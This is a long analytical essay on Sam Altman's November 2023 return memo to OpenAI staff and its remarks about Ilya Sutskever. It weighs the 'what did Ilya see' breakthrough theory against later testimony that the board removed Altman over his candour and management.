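# Sam Altman's November 2023 return memo and its "zero ill will" line about Ilya Sutskever

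## What the memo said, and the twelve days before it

On 29 November 2023, Sam Altman announced in a memo to the staff of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, that he was returning as chief executive. The board had dismissed him twelve days earlier. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss him. Altman wrote of Sutskever, "I harbor zero ill will towards him." The memo appeared on OpenAI's blog the same day, with a message from Bret Taylor, the board's new chair.

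Altman and Sutskever helped found OpenAI in 2015. Altman, an entrepreneur and investor who had run the start-up incubator Y Combinator, became its chief executive in 2019. Sutskever was a researcher who had worked at the University of Toronto and then at Google on neural networks, the programs behind modern AI that learn from examples. Elon Musk, another founder, recruited him from Google (Fortune, 2024). With two colleagues, Sutskever had built AlexNet, a 2012 network that people in the field regard as AI's Big Bang, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

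OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2023, a non-profit with its own board controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting the largest investors. Metz (2023) noted in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that this arrangement drew criticism after the board used it.

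The old board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Removing Altman required four votes, so the outsiders needed at least one insider to join them, and Sutskever did.

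### From the removal to the agreement

The four directors removed Altman on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded after a review that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in doing its job. The announcement gave no other reason and no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, though they expected him to stay on as an employee, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Sutskever broke the news to Altman on a video call, according to Al-Sibai in *Sam Altman Says He Has "Zero Ill Will"*.

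Brockman resigned the same day, as did three researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). In pretrial testimony under oath on 1 October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". According to his account in the transcript, *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, OpenAI's executives then warned the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman came back. Meanwhile, the directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger that would have put Anthropic's people in charge, but the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea, and by his recollection the other directors were more open to it.

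Over the weekend the directors also negotiated over Altman's return but reached no agreement, and on Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to lead a new research team.

Sutskever changed sides on Monday 20 November. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that until that morning he had taken part in the negotiations as one of the four directors who had removed Altman. Then he wrote on X: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do all he could to reunite the company. He did not withdraw any of his or the other directors' complaints about Altman, so several newspapers went a little beyond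 his words when they treated the post as a recantation.

He also signed a letter in which employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The signatories complained that the board had produced no evidence of wrongdoing and had negotiated in bad faith, and they demanded that all current directors resign. Murati's name came first and Sutskever's was close behind, according to a later account in Fortune (2024). When Hetzner and Ivanova reported on the letter that Monday morning, more than 500 people had signed. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. His explanation fits the executives' warning he had described in his deposition, but he gave it under questioning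 more than two years after signing.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return, and Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new "initial board" with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. GeekWire reported that week that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. Sutskever responded in a post on Wednesday, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I ..." (quoted in Mollman, 2023). The lawyers and directors took another week to complete the arrangements, and Altman then sent the return memo.

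### The passage on Sutskever

Altman devoted three sentences to Sutskever. In the first he wrote that he loved and respected him, and called him "a guiding light of the field and a gem of a human being". In the second he said he had "zero ill will" towards him. Both describe Altman's own feelings, which no outsider could check at the time. They also don't commit him to anything in particular, since he could bear Sutskever no grudge and still prefer not to work with him. But denying ill will towards someone implies that the person has given some cause for it, and Altman wrote nothing of the kind about D'Angelo, Toner or McCauley, who had voted the same way as Sutskever. The denial is as near as he came in the memo to acknowledging that Sutskever had done something to him.

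Altman begins the third sentence by stating that Sutskever "will no longer serve on the board". This was no longer news, because the loss of his seat had been part of the agreement eight days earlier. It is also hard to read as a punishment, since Sutskever had signed a letter calling on every director, himself included, to resign, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at this point. Of the six members of the old board, only D'Angelo remained.

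Altman was less definite about Sutskever's future. He wrote, "We hope to continue our working relationship", which suggests the arrangement was not yet settled. The "we" is ambiguous. It may mean Altman and Sutskever, in which case both men hoped for this, or the company, in which case Altman was speaking for only one side. Metz took "we" to mean the company in the final clause, where Altman wrote that "we" were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI", and the separate "he" supports that reading. The clause is worded as a question of how Sutskever would stay, not whether, but Altman named no role or date and did not mention the title of chief scientist. By contrast, the memo's second sentence restored Murati as chief technology officer. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* fairly described Sutskever's future at the company as uncertain.

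Techgriffin's *Sam Altman officially returns to OpenAI as CEO* (2023) misquotes Altman as writing "no ill will" instead of "zero", which Business Insider India's *Sam Altman says he harbors 'zero ill will'* (2023) quotes correctly. The change doesn't affect the meaning. Fortune's report on Sutskever's departure makes a more serious mistake. It says Sutskever announced in a blog post that he would not return to the board and that the company was discussing how he could continue, but Altman wrote those words. The error makes Altman's account of unfinished talks read as Sutskever's own statement that he was content with them.

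### The rest of the return memo

The passage on Sutskever opens a long series of acknowledgements, which Altman introduced by saying that he would like to share some thanks. It is the only paragraph in the series that doesn't thank anyone, though it does express affection. Altman told D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner that he was grateful to them for working towards a solution, thanked Toner and McCauley again for their effort, and looked forward to working with D'Angelo. He thanked Shear for a "key and constructive role". The significance of this difference is unclear, because the three directors had just negotiated a settlement with him, and it would have been odd to thank Sutskever for a removal that Sutskever publicly regretted. The affection should also be read cautiously, because Altman wrote effusively throughout the memo. He felt "so, so good" about OpenAI's chances, and he signed the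 message "Love, Sam".

Other parts of the memo could be read as signs of a rift, but each has another plausible explanation. Altman listed seventeen members of the leadership team by first name as people "clearly ready to run the company without me", and Sutskever is not among them. However, the list ends with "and many more" and also leaves out Brockman, whom Altman had just called his partner in running the company. Altman wrote that he would work with Murati on his first priority, which was to advance the research plan and invest further in safety. This can look like a slight to Sutskever, the chief scientist. But the old board, which included Sutskever, had stated on 17 November that Murati already led research, product and safety, so the arrangement predated the quarrel. Altman also welcomed back Pachocki and two other researchers, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry, who had "rejoined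 to move us and our research forward". They had resigned over his removal, so he had good reason to thank them.

These omissions show very little, and they don't reveal a decision to push Sutskever out. They are consistent with his future role not yet being agreed, which Altman had already acknowledged in writing. Altman also wrote that OpenAI "didn't lose a single employee", which was true only if Sutskever still counted as one, and this suggests that no such decision had been made.

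The second priority was to keep improving and selling products. The third was for Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to build "a board of diverse perspectives", improve the company's governance and oversee an independent review of recent events. Axios summarized the three priorities as safety, products and expanding the board, leaving out research, which Altman had put first. WRAL TechWire pointed out that calling the board "initial" signalled that more directors would follow. Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

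According to Axios, the outgoing directors had secured a commitment to investigate both Altman's conduct and the events that led to his removal. The return memo used softer wording, promising a review of "recent events" without mentioning anyone's conduct.

In his own message, Taylor thanked the employees and welcomed Altman, Murati and Brockman back as the company's leaders, without naming Sutskever. He promised a larger board with a wider range of expertise, a committee of directors to oversee the review, and a governance structure that users, employees and partners could trust.

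On 8 December, Bret Taylor said that he and Summers made up the committee and had chosen the law firm WilmerHale. D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman, was not on it, although Altman had named him as one of the overseers. The WilmerHale review ended in March 2024 and found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but the published summary did not explain why, as Fortune (2024) observed.

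### What Altman left out

Altman did not write in his return memo that anyone had dismissed him. He said he was "returning" and called the preceding days an "unclear and unprecedented situation" and a "crisis". He neither repeated nor answered the old board's charge that he had lacked candour. He also did not mention that Sutskever had voted to remove him, told him the news, and written a 52-page memo against him, which Sutskever sent to the three outside directors before the removal. When The Verge pressed him in an interview at about the same time, he repeatedly declined to say why the board had fired him, as OODA Loop recorded. He said that he welcomed the review. Toner explained slightly more in her resignation statement, quoted by Gizmodo, saying that the directors had acted over their ability to supervise the company, not to slow its work.

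Altman did not mention a research discovery either. He used the term AGI twice, both times for what OpenAI's staff were trying to build, and he called the research roadmap "clear". A letter thanking employees, which the company published on its blog the same day, was an unlikely place to disclose or deny a secret result, so his silence is almost no evidence either way. People were already asking "What did Ilya see?" online, and the memo did not answer them.

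## The view that Sutskever had seen a dangerous breakthrough

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had ridiculed people who fear AI as "doomers", gave the question its famous wording late on Thursday 23 November 2023, when he wrote on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" A few hours later Musk replied that something had "scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam" and asked what it was, as Mollman reported that weekend. The copy of Andreessen's post in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) is dated 24 November, probably because of the time zone. Manning's *What did Ilya see?*, the opening chapter of a later book, reverses the order of the two posts.

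Andreessen and Musk posted five or six days before the return memo, so the question was already circulating when Altman wrote it. Andreessen only asked the question, while Musk asserted that Sutskever had been frightened, which nobody had established. Musk had leaned toward that view since the weekend of Altman's removal, when he wrote that the public should know why the board had taken "such drastic action", given the risk and power of advanced AI, and agreed with a user who suspected a "bombshell variable". He had left OpenAI years earlier on bad terms and now owned a competitor, xAI, and nothing in his posts suggests that he had inside knowledge.

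By May 2024 the question had become "a common refrain" among people who follow AI, according to Hetzner. It lasted partly because a possible answer was available from the start. Anna Tong, Jeffrey Dastin and Krystal Hu had published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) in Reuters on the evening of 22 November, a day before Andreessen's post.

### The argument at its strongest

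Nobody close to the events set the case out in full, but its parts were all public by the end of November 2023 and they fit together reasonably well:

1. Sutskever was well placed to see a dangerous result early. He was chief scientist, and since July 2023 he and a colleague, Jan Leike, had led a team working on how people could keep control of machines far more capable than themselves. The news site The Information even reported that Sutskever had spearheaded the breakthrough, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company*.
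2. Before the removal, several OpenAI researchers wrote to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two people told Reuters so.
3. OpenAI then acknowledged to its staff both a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") and a letter to the board, according to one of those people.
4. On 16 November, the day before the removal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that "in the last couple weeks" he had been in the room as OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance".
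5. Neither the old board nor Sutskever gave a concrete reason for the removal. People might behave like this if the reason were a secret they had to keep.

If all of this is true, Sutskever may have voted to remove Altman because he saw the result and decided that Altman could not be trusted with it.

The return memo can be made to fit this view. On this reading, Altman praised Sutskever because he needed the goodwill of someone who knew about the breakthrough, and he offered to discuss a future role to keep him at the company. He gave no reason for the removal because the real one would have alarmed governments and the public. His promise of more investment in "full-stack safety efforts" could be read as an admission that something in the research needed monitoring.

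But Altman had ordinary reasons to write the same memo. The only charge on record concerned his own candour, and a review was about to begin. He also had to calm a shaken staff, and he said he wanted to keep Sutskever, a famous scientist. He would probably have offered praise without reasons whether or not a discovery had led to the removal, so the memo isn't enough to support this view.

### The letter and the project

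Sutskever's position gave him access to OpenAI's work and a professional reason to worry about it, and this is the easiest part of the case to accept. In *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*, Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues described him as responsible for limiting the harm that OpenAI's AI might do to society. They also reported that employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough.

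However, access shows only that he could have seen something. If he had led the work himself, as The Information reported, it seems unlikely that the result suddenly horrified him. It is more plausible that he feared what Altman would do with it. Reuters' sources lend this some support, since they said the board's grievances included a concern about "commercializing advances before understanding the consequences".

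The evidence for the letter is much weaker. Reuters could not obtain a copy, and the researchers said to have written it did not respond. The two sources described it as one factor in a longer list of grievances. Reuters also softened its report. An early version called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman", and cited a source who said Murati had told employees that the letter "precipitated" the board's actions. The later version called them only "key developments" before the removal, no longer stating that they caused it, and replaced the claim about Murati with a mention of an internal message acknowledging the project and a letter. The stronger claim is still the title of a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*, where one participant asked for the words "Reuters reports" to be added.

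The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) states that an OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, "refuted" the account of what Murati had told staff, but her quoted words are weaker. She said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about and had not commented on whether they were accurate. She did not deny that a letter existed. A separate, unnamed source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no role in Altman's removal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) concluded that it was unclear whether anyone had written the letter.

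Two anonymous people contradict a third, and none of them produced a document. These reports do not establish whether the letter reached the directors, who could have received such a letter and acted for other reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion.

The existence of Q* is better supported. In the same passage, The Atlantic reported that two people familiar with the project had confirmed that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to mathematics. They doubted that it was enough of a breakthrough to cause existential dread.

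According to Reuters, which could not verify the claim, Q* could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students when given vast computing power. The researchers cared about how the system solved these simple problems. The language models of 2023 produced text by predicting the next word, and their answers to the same question could vary widely. A math problem has one right answer, so a model that found it reliably might be reasoning. The Information reported that Q* could solve problems it had not seen before, which was difficult for models then, and called its own reporting "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. It also quoted Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the industry, who mocked the excitement by pointing to a Microsoft chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, that had denied the existence of Australia.

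AI has since advanced far beyond grade-school mathematics. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and AI has since solved open research problems. The researchers had better grounds for optimism about where such work could lead than Marcus allowed. But this later progress does not show that Q* was dangerous in November 2023. Reuters' sources did not specify which safety concerns the letter raised, and nothing they described Q* doing at the time could have hurt anyone.

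### Timing, silence and the change of mind

Altman did make the remark at the summit, and it suggests that OpenAI had made some recent advance. But he did not name Q*, and he was a chief executive promoting his company to world leaders. He said it was the fourth such moment in OpenAI's history, and the board had not dismissed him after any of the others. It would also be odd for him to boast in public about an advance he was supposedly mishandling in secret.

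The dates are a bigger problem for this view. Sutskever confirmed at the Musk trial in May 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). A discovery made in the first half of November 2023 therefore cannot have given him the idea and could at most have decided the timing. None of the accounts of his testimony cited here mentions a discovery.

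The directors' silence looked more suspicious in November 2023 than it does now. Their public charge, a lack of candour, was general enough to fit almost any explanation. On the evening of the return memo, Toner (2023) said the reason was the board's ability to supervise the company, and one reader replied that she had managed "to say literally nothing" in five posts. The complaint has some force, because a board also fails to supervise if nobody tells it about a dangerous result. But The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI* reported that in December she told the Wall Street Journal the decision was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. In video testimony for the Musk trial, she spoke of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

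Toner had voted to remove Altman and had no obvious wish to protect him. The public was mocking the directors for acting without a reason, and a frightening discovery would have been their best defence. Confidentiality might explain why they did not use it that week, but it is a poor explanation for why she gave a different reason in December and again as a witness.

Shear, who ran the company for about two days during the crisis, had also said that the board did not act over any specific safety issue. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how strong this evidence was. He had reportedly failed to get the directors' detailed reasoning in writing, so he may only have been repeating what they told him.

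Sutskever's conduct is also hard to reconcile with alarm at a discovery. He voted to remove Altman on a Friday, and by Monday he had signed the employees' letter. If he had believed that Altman was about to mishandle something that threatened humanity, the danger would have been the same on Monday, yet he was now asking to put Altman back in charge with a weaker check on him.

Sutskever could have feared a breakthrough and still signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. By Monday, Altman and most of the staff seemed likely to move to Microsoft and take their knowledge with them. A frightened man might reasonably have preferred Altman at OpenAI, under some kind of non-profit board, to Altman at a far larger company without one. But this does not explain Sutskever's delight on Wednesday, once Altman's return was agreed. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he also wrote that he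 was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", as Hetzner reported. People tend to be polite when they leave a job, but he could have been polite without vouching for the company's safety. He may have worried about research in general, but his behaviour fits badly with his having seen something terrible.

### Altman's answers

On 29 November, the day of the return memo, Altman and Murati spoke to The Verge by telephone, and Altman declined to explain his dismissal. Asked why the directors had lost trust in him, he said it would be "a better question for them", and he would not describe the "real misunderstandings" he had mentioned on X that day. He said he did not want to interfere with the review. PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* shows how some readers took his answers.

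He was hardly more open about Q*. "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak," he said, then added that he expected progress to remain rapid and that OpenAI would work hard to make the technology safe. By calling the report a leak, he came close to confirming that the project existed. He did not say that it was dangerous or had anything to do with his removal. One repost of the interview nevertheless has a headline in which he "seems to admit" to a secret project that could threaten humanity.

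Murati gave the only direct denial. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI's approach to safety work would change as a result of the events, she answered, "No. This has nothing to do with safety." BGR's *Sam Altman Won't Explain Why OpenAI Fired Him* treated her answer as settling the matter. Her answer is useful evidence because she was a senior insider, but the question was about future work, and she was on a call with the chief executive she again reported to.

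Lex Fridman asked Altman about this view on his podcast in March 2024. In *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman mentioned a "meme" that Sutskever might have seen AGI and become worried, and asked what Sutskever had seen. "Ilya has not seen AGI," Altman replied. "None of us have seen AGI." He then expressed affection for Sutskever and praised him for taking the safety concerns around AGI very seriously, including its effects on society.

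Altman's denial could be true even if Q* had badly frightened Sutskever. Reuters' sources had never claimed that Q* was AGI, only that some people at OpenAI thought it could be a breakthrough on the way there. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, noticed that Altman had chosen his words carefully, and thought they clearly implied that whatever Sutskever saw had made him concerned about safety.

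That reading is possible, but "clearly" is too strong. Fridman had raised the worry in his question, and Altman responded by describing a lasting trait of Sutskever's and conversations over "the last couple of years". He did not mention any incident. Mowshowitz is right that Altman could easily have said, as Murati had, that safety played no part in the removal, but did not.

Altman also had two conflicting interests in how his removal was explained. The old board had accused him of lacking candour, so a story about a conscientious scientist's fears for humanity reflected better on him than one about his own honesty. But he was selling AI products, which gave him reason to play down any danger in the research behind them. The first interest would lead him to hint at a safety worry and the second to deny one, so it is hard to know which way to correct for his bias. Sutskever is the better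 witness to his own motives. Reuters reported that when he testified in May 2026, he did connect the removal with safety, but through Altman's behaviour, which he called "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

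## The view that the quarrel was about Altman's honesty and management

Sutskever gave his fullest account of the removal in his October 2025 deposition. Only excerpts are public. The page numbers in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy, jump from 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. In the excerpts, he told lawyers for Musk and OpenAI how he came to write the board memo, what he wanted the directors to do about it, and how little of it he had checked.

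Sutskever said he had been talking to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley about Altman's conduct when D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, asked him for supporting screenshots. He compiled 52 pages, and on the first he alleged that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He had already told the three directors this, and they had expressed concern. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination".

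Sutskever sent the memo to the board as a disappearing email because he was worried that it would leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear", so he did not send it to him. A director who had received the documents told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, for their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, that Sutskever "was terrified". Musk may therefore have been right that Sutskever was scared. But the director was talking about how secretly Sutskever had sent the documents, and Sutskever seems to have feared that Altman would find out.

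Farrow and Marantz put the material at about seventy pages, not 52. The two figures probably measure different things. Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman, and the reporters were describing everything he had compiled about both men.

### At least a year

The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever had been waiting for a moment when the "board dynamics" would allow the directors to replace Altman, and he confirmed this when Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read him the sentence. He said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He had been considering the removal for "at least a year", but he objected to the word "planning" because for most of that time it had not seemed feasible.

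Reuters reported that Sutskever testified at the Musk trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. That goes further than his deposition, in which he said he had thought about removing Altman for a year but collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them. He also testified at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

Some of Sutskever's grievances dated from more than a year before the removal, when OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. One concerned Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions.

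Sutskever had considered removing Altman for so long that a discovery could explain at most the timing. His testimony offers a more ordinary explanation, that he had lacked the votes until then. This explains why the removal became possible in 2023, but not why it happened in November.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed her leaving the board, which he supported at one point. Yet Altman's removal took four votes, and hers was one of them. Someone carrying out a year-old plot against Altman would be unlikely to have helped him get rid of a likely ally, so Sutskever's objection to the word "planning" seems fair. Something could also have hardened his view in the last few weeks, though he does not mention a research result in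 the public excerpts.

### What the allegations rested on

The best-documented allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023. The company's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. According to Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever wrote that Altman had told Murati the model did not need this review, citing the general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression."

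Sutskever put this in a section whose heading accused Altman of lying to Murati, and all the screenshots there came from her. He told Eddy that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but later realized he had not.

Kwon's message is still good evidence, because he wrote it at the time and had no part in the removal. It shows that Kwon did not recognize the opinion Altman had attributed to him, but not that Altman knowingly misreported it. An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal".

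The evidence for the allegation about Y Combinator was much weaker. Sutskever wrote that the incubator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and did not check it with Lightcap.

The account of Altman's departure from Y Combinator may still be partly true. Altman denies that the firm fired him, and its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that it only wanted him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. But Farrow and Marantz report that Graham told colleagues privately that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Sutskever had none of this reporting in 2023, when he gave the directors hearsay in a document meant to persuade them to dismiss Altman.

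Sutskever did have first-hand knowledge of a third episode. He wrote that Altman had lied to him and pitted him against "Jakub", evidently Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told the two of them "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". But Sutskever also had a grievance, since he believed that Altman had undermined him. Pachocki, who had heard the other version from Altman, resigned when the board removed Altman.

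People who dislike saying no also tell colleagues conflicting things. Altman told The New Yorker that he had tended, especially early in his career, "to be too much of a conflict avoider". Conflict avoidance could explain the episodes with Pachocki and Amodei without any intent to deceive. It less convincingly explains the GPT-4 Turbo episode, in which Altman reportedly attributed a specific legal opinion to a colleague who did not recognize it.

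### What Sutskever conceded

The board memo depended heavily on Murati. Sutskever said that "most or all" of the screenshots had come from her, and that he had "fully believed" what she told him. He had not spoken to Kwon, Lightcap or others named in the memo. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he never discussed this with them afterwards and did not know whether they had done so.

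He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. These are serious admissions from the man who wrote the main document against Altman. He had a year to think about the removal but apparently didn't test his evidence in that time.

However, Sutskever did not withdraw his conclusions. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

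### The other witnesses

Murati, the source of much of this evidence, repeated it under oath in a video deposition that jurors at the Musk trial saw on 6 May 2026. According to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth when he said OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from the safety board's review, and she answered "No". Reports of her testimony do not name the model, but the details match the GPT-4 Turbo episode. She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", as Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quoted her. She then made sure the model went through the review anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

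Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati also agreed that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. She answered "Not always" when asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023.

Her testimony suggests that Sutskever relayed her complaints accurately, but it doesn't independently support them, because she was his source. She also described her criticism as "completely management related", and in November 2023 her name came first on the letter demanding Altman's return. Signing the letter is compatible with her complaints, since someone can think a chief executive misleads people and still prefer his return to the company's collapse.

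Toner and McCauley had their own reasons for distrusting Altman. Farrow and Marantz report that in December 2022 he assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, OpenAI's forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial of them. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked if she knew that Microsoft had launched an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety check. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. These incidents happened eleven months before the removal and did not depend on Murati's screenshots, so they are the best evidence that the outside directors were not simply taking Sutskever's word.

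Toner said at the trial that one starting point for the decision was when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley also testified about the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors had faulted Altman's honesty and integrity.

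All these witnesses had a stake in the dispute. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, and they were defending a decision that much of the industry had ridiculed. Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies. But Sutskever testified that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, according to Reuters, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He confirmed his accusations even though he had a strong financial reason to play them down.

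Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the old board had judged Altman correctly.

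### The WilmerHale review

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its own inquiry, carried out by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that they had interviewed him. They found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his removal. They ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

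The lawyers also concluded that the old board's announcement of 17 November had accurately stated its reasons. If so, the charge that Altman was "not consistently candid" was not meant to hide a secret discovery. But the lawyers did not say whether the charge was true. They found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. Sutskever's later admissions support this last finding.

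Taylor announced that the new board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. He also told reporters that the board that removed them had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Taylor joined the board after the removal, so his favourable view of Altman is based on the review and what he has seen since, not on first-hand knowledge of the events that led to the removal.

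It is hard to know how much weight the review deserves. OpenAI published only the summary, and Farrow and Marantz report that WilmerHale never wrote a full report but briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Six people close to the inquiry told the two reporters that it seemed designed to limit transparency, and one employee complained that the investigators cared only about the events of Altman's removal and not about "the history of his integrity". Some of the lawyers replied that the review was independent and had followed the facts. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

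The findings about the directors' motives are more reliable than the verdict on Altman. The initial board had good reason to want a conclusion that let him stay, but Toner, who had no such reason, also said the cause was a loss of trust and not AI safety.

### Where safety comes in

The documents Sutskever sent did concern safety in one sense, because Farrow and Marantz, who read them, report that he alleged Altman had deceived executives and directors about internal safety procedures. Sutskever's doubts about Altman grew as he became convinced that OpenAI was getting close to AGI, and he told another director that he did not think Altman was the right person to "have his finger on the button".

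This is a worry about who is in charge, which is different from alarm at a particular system. It requires only the beliefs that AGI is coming and that Altman cannot be trusted with it. Sutskever could have held both without seeing anything frightening in a laboratory. His allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, for example, was that Altman had misled a colleague about whether the model needed a safety review, not that the model was dangerous. Someone who would lie about the review of a fairly safe model might do so again with a dangerous one.

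The distinction also largely reconciles his account with the WilmerHale review, since directors can lose trust in a CEO for misreporting safety reviews without thinking the company's products are unsafe. But OpenAI's summary overstates how separate the two issues were, because it omits that several of the incidents that damaged the directors' trust were about safety reviews.

Farrow and Marantz describe no particular system that alarmed Sutskever. If there had been one, the documents he sent to the directors were the natural place to write about it, because he was trying to persuade them to act, though he might have left out the most sensitive details for fear of a leak. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz summarizing the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no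 single decisive piece of evidence, and many of the incidents look minor on their own, such as Altman reportedly offering two people the same job.

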